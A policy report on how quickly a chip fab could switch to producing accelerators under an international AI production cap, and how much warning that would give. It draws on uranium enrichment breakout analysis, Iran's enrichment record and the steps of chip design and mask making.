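# How quickly a chip fab could switch to capped AI accelerators, and how much warning that would give

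## What would a cap on AI chips restrict, and what would count as breakout?

An AI accelerator is a chip for training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the usual standard for comparison. A cap on AI chips would limit how many accelerators the world makes each year, but would not limit other chips, such as phone and PC processors. Some proposals for an international agreement on advanced AI include such a cap. The cap would be vulnerable because many of the factories that make phone processors can also make accelerators. A government that wanted to abandon the agreement or cheat on it could switch such a factory to accelerators. Other governments would need to know how long the switch takes and how much of that time would be left once they noticed it.

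Arms-control specialists have worked on a similar problem for decades. A plant that enriches uranium for power reactors can also enrich it for bombs. Specialists call a rapid switch from the permitted product to the forbidden one "breakout".

### How a chip is made

Engineers first lay out the chip's transistors and wiring in software. They design the layout for a specific process node, a generation of manufacturing technology such as N5 or N3 at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), because each node has its own rules about how small and close together features can be. They then send the finished design for mask making, a step called tapeout. A mask shop writes the pattern of each layer onto one or more plates, and the plates for one design make up its mask set.

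A chip factory, or fab, makes chips on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 mm across. Machines lay a thin film on the wafer and coat it with a light-sensitive material. A lithography scanner prints a pattern from a mask, and other machines etch the film, implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, add metal or polish the surface flat. The wafer passes through the same kinds of machine dozens of times as its layers are built up. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

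A finished wafer holds several hundred phone processors or a few dozen of the largest accelerators, called dies until they are packaged. Testers probe the dies to find the ones that work, and a saw cuts the wafer apart. A phone processor then needs a fairly simple package, but most accelerators need advanced packaging, in which a plant mounts one or more processor dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a base with very dense wiring. TSMC calls its version CoWoS. After a last round of tests, the accelerator goes to a server maker.

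An accelerator die differs from a phone processor on the same node mostly in its mask set. The two share machines, chemicals and much of the sequence of steps. Fabs carry wafers between machines in sealed boxes of up to 25, and a scanner can change masks between batches, so accelerators can follow phone processors through the same line on the same day. But a fab equipped only for older nodes, where many car chips are made, cannot print a design drawn for N5. The overlap also ends when the wafer leaves the fab, because accelerators need HBM and CoWoS and phone processors don't. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, points out that few firms control those later steps: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the HBM, and no rival to TSMC's CoWoS operates at a comparable scale or yield.

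### The draft agreement and its production limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full draft text of a treaty that could include such a cap. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the draft as an agreement between the United States and China that other nations would join later. The agreement would ban large training runs and require each party to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored facility. An Executive Council, initially made up of the two founding states, would govern it, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections.

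Article VI would require monitoring of HBM production and of AI chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until they are installed in a declared facility. AI chip production would stop wherever inspectors could not track it. Paragraph 7 allows the Executive Council to limit the number of AI chips made each year to prevent "excess chip production capacity that could enable rapid breakout". The limit should leave room to replace ageing chips and to expand modestly for approved uses. The draft gives no figure and does not require the Council to set a limit.

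That purpose concerns capacity, but the limit applies to output. Paragraph 6 does not restrict trade among the parties in non-AI advanced chips or the equipment for making them. A country could therefore keep to a low cap on accelerators while expanding its fabs to make phone processors, and could later switch any of the added capacity on a suitable node to accelerators. The draft is stricter about equipment for AI chips, which can be transferred only with the consent of the whole Executive Council. But an EUV scanner can be used to make both kinds of chip, and the draft does not specify which rule applies when a fab buys one for phone processors.

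Scher and colleagues see a danger in manufacturing capacity because accelerators are typically used for only a few years, whereas a factory can keep producing them for many. They say it would be "especially concerning" if a country joined the agreement, built up an AI chip industry under its protection and then withdrew. For this reason, they would guard chip-making equipment more closely than chips, and Article XV would require a withdrawing state to give 12 months' notice and, during those months, hand over its advanced chip-making equipment or make it permanently unusable. They acknowledge that this might not always work, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

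The paper also considers a harsher design, in which the world would dismantle its AI chips and the industry that makes them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary infrastructure. The paper argues for letting production continue because accelerators have valuable uses and monitoring appears feasible. The supply chain is narrow. At the time of the draft, TSMC made about 90 percent of the most advanced AI processors, most of them on versions of its five-nanometre node, which perhaps two or three plants supported. The paper notes that some of the same processes make smartphone chips, but concludes only that monitoring would have small side effects, since inspectors could easily tell the chips apart. It does not estimate how fast a plant could switch from one to the other.

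Production caps are still an unusual proposal. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for AI agreements and found that two would cap chip production, while six would track it. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) say inspectors might check that a fab makes no more than a maximum number of chips, or that it makes only authorised designs. They rate the technology for such inspections as needing significant further work, but see no technical hurdle to verifying that a fab has shut down. Under a cap, inspectors would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden work in a fab running at full capacity.

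Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips. This report assumes that the agreement nonetheless defines capped chips well enough for them to be identified.

### Breakout in the case of uranium

Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent U-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in reactors and bombs. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Low-enriched uranium (LEU) contains less than 20 percent U-235, and fuel for power reactors typically contains 3 to 5 percent. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains 20 percent or more, and weapons-grade material contains about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can make all of these, as a former US nuclear official explains in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), though the operator has to run them differently.

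An agreement on enrichment can limit the stock of enriched uranium, its level of enrichment, and the number and type of centrifuges. The former official compares these to sliders. A negotiator can concede a larger stock in return for fewer centrifuges. Breakout time, the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, gives negotiators a common unit for judging such trades. In the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, American negotiators had instructions to seek a breakout time of one year and keep it there for at least a decade. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) quotes an official who called the concept "a useful metric" for putting numbers on negotiating goals. The measure is still used, though the deal is effectively no longer in force.

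Breakout time also indicates how long other countries would have to respond. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020), supporters of the Iran nuclear deal valued its twelve-month breakout time as a buffer in which other countries could act. The think tank JINSA (2022) judged that with a breakout time of less than two months, the United States and its partners might struggle to detect a dash for a bomb and respond effectively.

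Both the Association and the Congressional Research Service warn against reading too much into breakout time. It measures what a country could do, not what its leaders intend. It covers only the time needed to produce the nuclear material, and building a working weapon would take longer. The one-year estimate for Iran also assumed that the country would use its declared plants, while the US government thought it more likely to use secret ones.

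### Breakout time and warning time for chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares training AI models to enriching uranium, and chips to the uranium itself, since both are hard-to-produce inputs that governments might regulate. For a production cap, the fab is a closer match to the enrichment plant, because it is the facility that can switch from making a permitted product to making a restricted one.

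Breakout time for chips is the time from the first forbidden act to a significant number of finished capped chips. Like the uranium measure, it covers only the time to produce the material, so it excludes building a data centre and training a model. The MIRI draft uses a broader definition, in which breakout time runs until a group succeeds in creating superintelligence.

Breakout can be open or covert. In an open breakout a state leaves the agreement or breaks it in plain view, and produces as fast as it can. In a covert breakout it makes capped chips in secret while claiming to comply. The two differ in how long others take to find out, and that delay determines the warning time:

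warning time = breakout time − time taken to detect

If a breakout takes six months and inspectors discover it after four, two months of warning remain. If discovery takes seven months, the chips have already been made and there is no warning. In an open breakout, detection takes almost no time, so the warning is nearly as long as the breakout. Nuclear inspectors use a related concept, the International Atomic Energy Agency's "detection time", which the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center reports as the longest time that may pass between the diversion of a given amount of material and its discovery.

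Breakout time starts at the first forbidden act, so anything a state may lawfully do beforehand shortens it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a switch has three stages that must happen in sequence and take six, four and three months, and that inspectors notice a breach after two months. If all three stages are forbidden, breakout takes 13 months and leaves 11 months of warning. If the first two are lawful, a state can complete them in advance, so breakout takes three months and leaves one month of warning. Others may well see the preparation, but it will not be a breach. Similarly, Brookings (2015) estimates that a country with a permitted stock of reactor fuel has already done 60 to 70 percent of the work for a uranium bomb.

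A cap leaves a state closer to breakout than a ban would, because a state that may make some accelerators each year will already have a proven design, a mask set and access to packaging. Its first violation might simply be exceeding its quota, and when that happens depends on what the agreement counts. The breach would come early if the agreement counts wafers as they enter the fab, but if it counts finished accelerators, a state could lawfully stockpile large numbers of unpackaged dies. The draft refers only to "total annual production of AI chips", which doesn't specify the stage at which chips are counted.

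Notice of withdrawal can add to the warning, since a state that honours a notice period announces its plans before it breaks any rule. Under the MIRI draft, an orderly exit would leave the state without a working advanced fab, so a state that wanted to keep one would have to defy Article XV, which would be its first forbidden act. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice, so that members can respond in time if a country outside the agreement has obtained the chips it needs and is starting to build a data centre. A longer notice period would give more warning of a member's departure, but it would also restrict members' response to an outsider for longer. Finke also notes that if an agreement has a fixed end date, AI developers who expect it to lapse can spend the remaining time preparing.

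Koopmanschap and Barten think a hidden fab for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because such a plant is so large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for the coming years. If they are right, a covert breakout with chips, unlike one with uranium, would have to happen inside a fab that inspectors already know about, with restricted chips made alongside permitted ones.

No one has fixed a "significant number" of chips in the way that the nuclear agency has fixed a significant quantity of HEU, 25 kilograms. The number would depend on what the cap is meant to prevent. The MIRI draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training. By the draft's calculation, 16 H100s would need two years to perform that many, so 1,000 would need about 12 days if they worked together as efficiently. A few thousand chips are therefore more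 than enough for one prohibited training run, but too few to help a state outbuild its rivals, as Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. A state with many accelerators on its territory could also seize those on the first day of an open breakout, without waiting for its fabs. New production matters most to a state that has few chips, that cannot use the ones it has because others can disable them, or that wants chips no inspector has ever counted.

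## How does an enrichment plant switch to weapons-grade uranium, and how fast?

Civilian and military enrichment plants differ only in how pipes connect the centrifuges, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*, and a plant sized to fuel one power reactor could make enough highly enriched uranium for about twenty bombs a year. How fast a plant can switch depends mainly on how enriched its starting material is, how much separation its centrifuges can do, and whether the pipes need rearranging.

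### Centrifuges, stages and cascades

In a gas centrifuge, a tall, thin cylinder called a rotor spins very fast inside a casing. The operator feeds uranium hexafluoride (UF6) gas, a compound of uranium and fluorine, into the rotor. A UF6 molecule with a U-238 atom is about 1 percent heavier than one with a U-235 atom, so the heavier molecules crowd slightly closer to the wall. Gas also circulates along the length of the rotor, which increases the separation. One stream, called the product, leaves one end with slightly more U-235 than the feed, and another, called the tails, leaves the other end with slightly less.

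Longer and faster rotors separate more but break more easily. *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021) traces how Iran moved from aluminium rotors in its first model, the IR-1, to carbon fibre in the IR-2m, IR-4 and IR-6. The IR-1 derives from Pakistan's P-1, whose design was based on plans stolen from the European enrichment company Urenco.

A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly. Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, modelled P-1-type centrifuges and found that the ratio of U-235 to U-238 is 1.26 to 1.48 times as high in the enriched output (the product) as in the depleted output (the tails). Operators therefore connect centrifuges in a chain of stages, called a cascade. The centrifuges in each stage process the same gas in parallel, sending their product to the next stage and their tails back to the previous one.

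Glaser reconstructed Iran's basic cascade from a 2006 interview with an Iranian official. The cascade had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. Natural uranium entered at the fifth stage, which had 24 machines, and the top stage probably had only one. For every 70 grams fed in per hour, the cascade yielded 7 grams enriched to 3.5 percent.

Such a cascade contains very little gas. Each machine in Glaser's model holds about 3.5 grams of UF6, so 164 of them hold less than 600 grams. When the operator changes the feed, a centrifuge settles into its new output within about an hour and a cascade within 24 to 48 hours. In a fab, by contrast, a wafer started for a new chip has to go through every step.

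### Why reactor fuel is most of the way to a bomb

The effort of enrichment is measured in separative work units (SWU). To calculate it, let F, P and W be the masses of feed, product and tails in kilograms, and let x be the fraction of U-235 in each:

F = P + W

F·x(F) = P·x(P) + W·x(W)

SWU = P·V(x(P)) + W·V(x(W)) − F·V(x(F))

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The first two equations express conservation of total uranium and of U-235. V is the value function, which is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. Glaser explains that its form follows from requiring that a machine's separative power not depend on the material passing through it. A centrifuge that does 4 SWU a year on natural uranium therefore also does 4 SWU a year on uranium enriched to 60 percent, at least under suitable operating conditions.

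Suppose an operator wants 1 kg of uranium at 90 percent, starts with natural uranium at 0.7 percent, and leaves 0.3 percent in the tails. The mass balance gives the feed:

F = (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.007 − 0.003) = 224.25 kg

That leaves 223.25 kg of tails. The value function is 1.7578 at 90 percent, 5.7713 at 0.3 percent and 4.8855 at 0.7 percent, so the work is:

1.7578 + (223.25 × 5.7713) − (224.25 × 4.8855) ≈ 194.6 SWU

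If the operator pauses at 4.5 percent enrichment, where V is 2.7801, making the final kilogram takes 21.36 kg of this material. The same equations give the work for each step.

| Step | Uranium fed in | Uranium produced | Work | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.7% to 4.5% | 224.25 kg | 21.36 kg | 134.8 SWU | 69% |
| 4.5% to 90% | 21.36 kg | 1 kg | 59.9 SWU | 31% |

The first step covers few percentage points but removes about 203 of the 223 kg of unwanted material, leaving the cascades less than a tenth of the original mass to process. By the time the uranium reaches 60 percent enrichment, the operator has done almost 98 percent of the work. These shares vary somewhat with the percentage of uranium-235 left in the tails. In a Pakistani plan that Glaser analysed, with different tails, 68 percent of the work went into reaching 3.5 percent enrichment.

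### Feeding the product back through the same cascades

The crudest way to reach a higher enrichment level is batch recycling, which means collecting the enriched product and putting it through the same cascades again. The operator doesn't have to change the piping but may have to slow the flow.

Glaser simulated the switch for cascades designed to enrich natural uranium to 3.5 percent. When fed 3.5 percent uranium instead, they enriched it to 16.3 percent. A cascade running at a lower flow then enriched that to 91.1 percent. Three first-pass cascades could supply one second-pass cascade. The first pass settled in a day or two, and the second reached 90 percent after about three and a half days.

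The method wastes uranium, because the tails from the final pass still contain 7.6 percent U-235, more than reactor fuel does. Producing each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes about 90 kg of 3.5 percent feed. A state with a large stock of such feed can accept the loss. Glaser calculated that 1,968 centrifuges in 12 cascades would produce 105 to 110 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year.

That output assumes 2.5 SWU a year from each machine. Voûte and Lincy estimated that the IR-1 actually achieved about 0.8 SWU a year, based on production that international inspectors had reported. At that rate, a plant of real IR-1s would have needed about three times as long as Glaser's model plant.

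### Re-piping cascades in series

An operator can waste less uranium by connecting cascades of different shapes, so that each one feeds the next and takes back the next one's tails. Glaser's example is the plan for a Libyan weapons programme, which used a Pakistani design and became public through a South African court case. Two cascades of 1,968 centrifuges each would enrich natural uranium to 3.5 percent. A cascade of 1,312 would take it to 20 percent, one of 456 to 60 percent, and one of 128 to 90 percent. The later cascades are smaller because the amount of material falls from 32 kg at 3.5 percent to 4.6 kg at 20 percent, 1.5 kg at 60 percent and 1 kg at 90 percent.

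To copy this arrangement, a civilian plant would have to rearrange about a third of its machines. Glaser gives no measured time for that work. He argues only that, for a state starting from natural uranium, re-piping would probably be worth the delay "even if reconfiguration took several months". He also doesn't say how long the complete series would take to settle, though it would presumably be longer than the day or two for one cascade, since each has to supply the next.

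His production rates allow a rough check of the argument. Starting from natural uranium with just under 6,000 machines, batch recycling would take about nine months to make 27.8 kg of 90 percent enriched uranium, which contains 25 kg of U-235. A re-piped plant would take just under four months, so re-piping would be faster overall only if the conversion took less than about five months.

With a stock of 3.5 percent uranium and about 2,000 machines, batch recycling would instead be faster, taking a little over three months. The re-piped series would take almost four, not counting the time to re-pipe, but would use about 890 kg of the stock instead of 2,500 kg. A state in a hurry would therefore re-pipe only if its stock was small, which is one reason Glaser stresses keeping such stocks low.

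### Cascades with connections that can change quickly

Iran has also built cascades that are easier to rearrange. In November 2022 it began making 60 percent uranium at Fordow, a deeply buried plant, by feeding 5 percent uranium into two connected cascades of 166 IR-6 centrifuges. One cascade had modified sub-headers, part of the pipework that carries gas to and from the machines. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2023) noted that these would let Iran change the cascade's configuration more easily.

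Inspectors soon saw such a change during an unannounced inspection on 21 January 2023, when they found the two cascades connected in a way that was "substantially different" from what Iran had declared. Iran then told the IAEA that it had made the switch on 16 January, after another unannounced inspection earlier that day. So the change took no more than five days, and by Iran's account less than one. The plant was still making uranium at up to 60 percent from 5 percent feed, so the episode shows how quickly Iran could change the connections, but not how quickly it could switch completely to weapons-grade production.

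Samples that inspectors took at Fordow the next day contained particles enriched to 83.7 percent. Iran said enrichment levels might have fluctuated by accident while it was starting 60 percent production or replacing a feed cylinder. That is physically plausible because, in Glaser's model, a centrifuge's product becomes more enriched when the operator reduces its feed. By the end of May 2023, the IAEA had no further questions about the particles. It had written to Iran separately about the undeclared change of connections on 23 January. In a reply the IAEA circulated, Iran called the agency's report erroneous and blamed a misunderstanding by inspectors.

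| Method | Time to reconfigure | Time for the gas to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Batch recycling | None for pipes; the operator adjusts the flow | 1–2 days for the first pass, about 4 for the second |
| Re-piping in series | Not measured; Glaser considers a delay of several months | Not given for the series; 1–2 days for one cascade |
| Easily changed connections | At most 5 days at Fordow in 2023 | Not given for the IR-6 cascades |

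### How the 2015 deal aimed for one year

In all three methods, settling takes days. A plant needs months only if it has a lot of separative work or extensive re-piping to do. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action) therefore restricted how much of the work Iran could do in advance and how fast it could do the rest.

For 15 years, the deal barred Iran from enriching uranium above 3.67 percent and from keeping more than 300 kg of enriched UF6, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium only at its Natanz plant, with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges. The deal also banned enrichment at Fordow, according to a 2023 article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Iran could test advanced centrifuges as long as it did not accumulate enriched uranium from them, and it had to store its excess machines.

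The SWU equations show how these limits combine. At 0.8 SWU each, 5,060 IR-1s can do about 4,050 SWU a year. Suppose Iran wanted 25 kg of U-235 in 90 percent uranium. Its whole permitted stock would supply little more than a quarter of that, and Iran would have to make the rest from natural uranium. The total work comes to about 4,450 SWU, or 13 months. Relaxing one limit at a time gives very different results:

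| Situation | Calculated enrichment time |
|---|---:|
| All limits in force | 13 months |
| Twice as many IR-1s | 6.6 months |
| Enough 3.67% uranium for the whole amount (about 740 kg) | 5.7 months |
| 5,060 IR-6s at 6.6 SWU each | 1.6 months |
| Enough 20% uranium for the whole amount (about 126 kg) | 1.5 months |

These calculations are idealised and use 0.3 percent tails. They leave out settling and re-piping, which would add time, and the possibility that Iran reinstalls its stored centrifuges, which would save time. They also show that a limit on centrifuges alone would not have been enough, because with the same 5,060 machines, a modest stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent would have cut the time from a year to six or seven weeks.

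### Iran's enrichment after the deal broke down

The United States left the nuclear deal in 2018 and restored sanctions, and Iran then breached many of the limits. By November 2020, Iran had installed a cascade of IR-2m centrifuges for production at Natanz. In April 2021, it began enriching to 60 percent at the pilot plant there. Voûte and Lincy report that by August it was using one cascade of 153 IR-4s and another of 164 IR-6s for this. Iran began enriching to 60 percent at Fordow in November 2022. The IAEA (2022) found that it was also running IR-1 cascades there in connected pairs to make 20 percent uranium.

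By May 2025 Iran was operating about 18,000 centrifuges at three plants, according to Iran Watch, a website of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control. Iran had 408.6 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, 274.5 kg at up to 20 percent and 5,508.8 kg at up to 5 percent. Iran Watch calculates that this uranium, if enriched further, would have been enough for more than two dozen weapons. Israeli and American strikes damaged all three plants in June 2025.

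Iran Watch also estimated how quickly Iran could make fuel for five weapons at secret sites, using centrifuges that had survived or that inspectors had never counted. It assumed a mix of IR-2m, IR-4 and IR-6 machines and 20 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent per weapon.

| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work | Time with 3,132 centrifuges | Time with 1,566 centrifuges |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
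| Natural | 22,425 kg | 19,463.8 SWU | 496 days | 992 days |
| Up to 5% | 2,135.7 kg | 5,987.0 SWU | 153 days | 305 days |
| Up to 60% | 167.0 kg | 560.5 SWU | 15 days | 29 days |

The work figures follow from the value function. Dividing the natural-uranium total by 100 kg of product gives 194.6 SWU per kilogram, the same as in the worked example, because Iran Watch uses the same tails and counts "up to 5 percent" material as 4.5 percent. Iran Watch treats the 60 percent stock as 54 percent, so its times for that stock are slightly too long.

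Iran Watch calculates the times by dividing the enrichment work needed by the amount the centrifuges can do in a day. As Iran Watch points out, this leaves out the time needed to build the site and to install and prepare the machines. It also leaves out the time needed for the gas to settle and to change connections. A few extra days would hardly matter for the slower routes. But the figure of 15 days for five weapons implies three days for the first, and Glaser's cascades took up to four days just to reach their final enrichment. A breakout time of a few days from 60 percent may therefore be shorter than the time the plant needs to start up.

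Steps before and after enrichment also take time. Natural uranium has to be converted to UF6 before it can enter a centrifuge, and the strikes heavily damaged Iran's declared conversion plant. After enrichment, technicians would have to turn the UF6 into metal and shape it into a weapon core. Before the strikes, estimates for finishing a weapon ranged from a few months to two years, although some of this work could be done during enrichment.

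An enrichment site can be small enough to keep secret. Iran Watch estimates that about 3,000 centrifuges would fit into 32,000 square feet, roughly the area of two ice hockey rinks. Inspectors have not been able to monitor Iran's centrifuge production since early 2021. If the number of advanced centrifuges Iran made between then and May 2025 was just 10 percent higher than the number it installed at declared sites, it would have more than 1,300 available for a secret site.

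### The inspectors' yardsticks

The IAEA plans its inspections around an amount of material and a time. The amount, called a significant quantity, is the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", according to the agency definition quoted in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. It allows for processing losses, so it is larger than the minimum needed for a bomb. A significant quantity is 75 kg of U-235 for uranium enriched below 20 percent and 25 kg of U-235 for highly enriched uranium (HEU). At 90 percent enrichment, it therefore weighs 27.8 kg in total, compared with Iran Watch's 20 kg per weapon.

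Conversion time is the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into finished metal parts for a weapon. The agency estimates 7 to 10 days for HEU metal, one to three weeks for HEU in pure compounds, and three to twelve months for LEU. Inspectors should be able to detect a diversion in roughly the conversion time, so the agency's timeliness goals are detection within one month for unirradiated HEU and within a year for LEU. This rule rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, quoted by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, that the state already has every plant it needs for the conversion, has tested the processes, and has built and tested the other parts of the weapon.

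These goals depend on the type of material and not on how many centrifuges a country has, which is a weakness for LEU. By Iran Watch's figures, 3,132 centrifuges could turn 5 percent uranium into fuel for one weapon in about 31 days, so an inspector who met the one-year goal for LEU could be 11 months late. The IAEA discovered the change at Fordow in five days because it was making unannounced visits there far more often than the one-month goal for HEU would require.

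### Iran and its inspectors in late 2026

Inspectors are now missing even the one-month goal. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the IAEA has been unable to verify Iran's most highly enriched uranium since the strikes of June 2025. The agency last estimated this stockpile at 440.9 kg, enriched to up to 60 percent. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) dates that figure to 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. If all of it were enriched to 60 percent, it would contain about 265 kg of U-235, more than ten significant quantities.

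Inspectors' access to Iran's nuclear sites has narrowed over the past year. In November 2025, the head of the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the sites that the strikes had not damaged. A year later, their only inspections in the latest quarter had been at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran has never let them back into the bombed sites. This November, it told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the United States was threatening further attacks.

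The three Iranian enrichment plants known to have been operating in June 2025 are destroyed or badly damaged. Iran had declared a fourth, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing stopped them. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the IAEA as saying it still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

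A new agreement could restore inspections, but there is none yet. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed on 8 April. In June, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum that gave them until 17 August to settle the future of the nuclear programme and of sanctions. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reports that they missed that deadline, though Iran's foreign minister said in early December that diplomacy remained possible.

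No one outside Iran can therefore give a reliable breakout time for the country today. The calculation is the same as in 2015, but the size of the usable stock and the number of working centrifuges are unknown. Iran Watch's estimates range from less than a month, if Iran can recover most of its material and some of its centrifuges and has a site ready for them, to several years, if it can recover little or nothing.

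## What must exist before a fab can start a different chip?

A fab that makes phone processors can't start making accelerators until it has masks for them, and a mask shop can't make those masks without a finished design for that fab's process. An enrichment plant, by contrast, can start making weapons-grade uranium with the machines and gas it already has. A state with neither the masks nor the design probably needs a year or more before its first accelerator wafer, while a state that already has the design needs only days or weeks to get the masks.

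### From a blank page to a finished layout

The designers of an accelerator first choose its architecture, including how many arithmetic units it needs, how much memory to place beside them, and how data will move between the processor and its HBM. Logic designers then write a description of the circuit that resembles program code. It specifies what each block computes in each clock cycle, but not where its transistors sit.

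Verification engineers look for errors in this description. They simulate the circuit running test programs and compare the results with the expected output. Because simulating a whole chip is very slow, they also load the design onto emulators, racks of reprogrammable hardware that imitate the chip faster. For some blocks, they can prove mathematically that the logic meets its specification. This work starts alongside logic design and often continues until tapeout, since an error found after manufacturing can delay the chip by months.

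In physical design, software converts the description into standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits, then places them on the die and draws the wires between them. Engineers repeat the process until every signal arrives on time and the chip stays within its power limit. Once further checks confirm that the layout matches the logic and meets the foundry's rules, the design is ready for tapeout.

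These stages overlap, so the total time for a project is more useful than a separate time for each stage. Google designed, verified, built and installed its first Tensor Processing Unit, an accelerator for its own data centres, in 15 months. That was fast for a fairly simple chip, which used an older 28-nanometre process and had no HBM. A team designing a large modern accelerator from scratch would probably need longer.

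Revising a design can be much quicker than creating a new one. Taalas makes chips with a particular AI model built into the circuitry. *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*, a 2026 report by the analyst firm Futurum, says Taalas tapes out a design every two months. Each design may take longer than that, because a company can work on several at once. But the pace suggests that a state with a working accelerator could prepare a variant in far less time than a new chip would take.

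### Why a design belongs to one process

A foundry gives its customers a process design kit, a set of files that describes its transistors and wires to the design software. The kit includes the layout rules for a manufacturing process and data such as how fast a transistor switches. Customers also use libraries of standard cells and ready-made blocks, such as memories and interfaces, that the foundry or its partners have prepared for the same process. By the end of 2025, TSMC had supplied around 4,000 design kits and had a catalogue of about 93,000 library items and blocks, according to its annual report.

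A company that moves a chip to another foundry can keep the architecture and most of the logic description. It has to replace the cells, memories and interfaces, then redo the placement, wiring and timing, because the new transistors have different sizes and speeds. It also needs new masks, because mask makers adjust the shapes on each mask to suit one fab's printing process. Two fabs that run the same version of a process can share a design, but Samsung or Intel can't make a TSMC design just because their nodes have similar names.

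Moving a design between processes in one foundry's family can be easier. TSMC chose to make the design rules for N3C, a cheaper version of its three-nanometre process, compatible with those for earlier versions, so customers can reuse existing blocks with little extra work. That compatibility doesn't extend to a move from N5 to N3.

A fab can be built and equipped before its design kit is ready. Futurum reports that the Japanese foundry Rapidus has finished its fab at Chitose, installed the machines and begun running test wafers for a two-nanometre process. It still has no kit ready for customers, because it needs measurements from those wafers to write one. Outside companies cannot complete a design for the fab until they have the kit.

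Breakout therefore depends mainly on whether a state has an accelerator design for a process that its own fabs run. A country that buys accelerators from abroad may own thousands of them but have no design to send to a mask shop. If a country's companies design accelerators for a foreign foundry, it is better placed, but it would have to repeat the physical design for a fab at home.

### How far AI tools shorten the work

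Rapidus and the design-software company Cadence are trying to speed up chip design with a system of AI agents that would coordinate the work from early architecture to the final checks before tapeout. They aim for a turnaround up to twice as fast as with conventional methods. Futurum regards Rapidus as a promising foundry but lists this claim as still unproven, so the figure shouldn't be used as a measured result in a breakout estimate.

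Rapidus also plans a tool for customers considering moving a chip design to its fab. The tool would translate a design made for a seven-, five- or four-nanometre process into a synthetic version for Rapidus's two-nanometre process, and predict its speed, power use and area. This would help the customer decide sooner whether to pay for a full design. The translated version is only a forecast, however, and the customer would still have to produce a layout fit for tapeout.

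Even if faster tools doubled the speed of design, they would shorten a breakout by less than half. If, for illustration, design takes 12 months and masks, wafers and packaging take another six, halving the design time cuts the total from 18 months to 12. A state that already has a suitable design, as many could under a cap, would save no time. Faster tools matter most for states that start without a design, because they could bring those states closer to the established producers.

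### How a mask shop makes a mask

The mask shop first converts the design into instructions for its machines. Because light blurs fine patterns, software alters the shapes and adds tiny features that don't print but help the intended pattern print correctly. A machine then uses electron beams to write the altered pattern onto a coated plate, and technicians develop and etch the plate. They inspect the plate against the design, repair any defects, clean it, fit a protective membrane if the mask needs one, and inspect it again.

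Writing the pattern used to be the slow part of making a mask. Older machines draw one shape at a time, so a more complicated mask takes longer. Multi-beam writers sweep the whole plate with hundreds of thousands of beams, switching each one on or off as it passes, so the writing time doesn't depend on the number of shapes. In 2017 Semiconductor Engineering reported that an early model from the Austrian company IMS Nanofabrication, with 262,144 beams, needed 10 hours for a mask that took a conventional machine 30 hours.

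The latest IMS mask writers have 590,000 beams. Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer (2026), in *Electron Multibeam Mask Writing for Leading-Edge Chip Manufacturing*, put the saving in writing time at more than tenfold for EUV masks at the two-nanometre node. They work for IMS, but one of its customers described a similar saving. Tekscend Photomask's *A New Era in European Semiconductor Technology* (2024) announced that a new IMS machine would cut writing time for complex designs from several days to between 7 and 12 hours.

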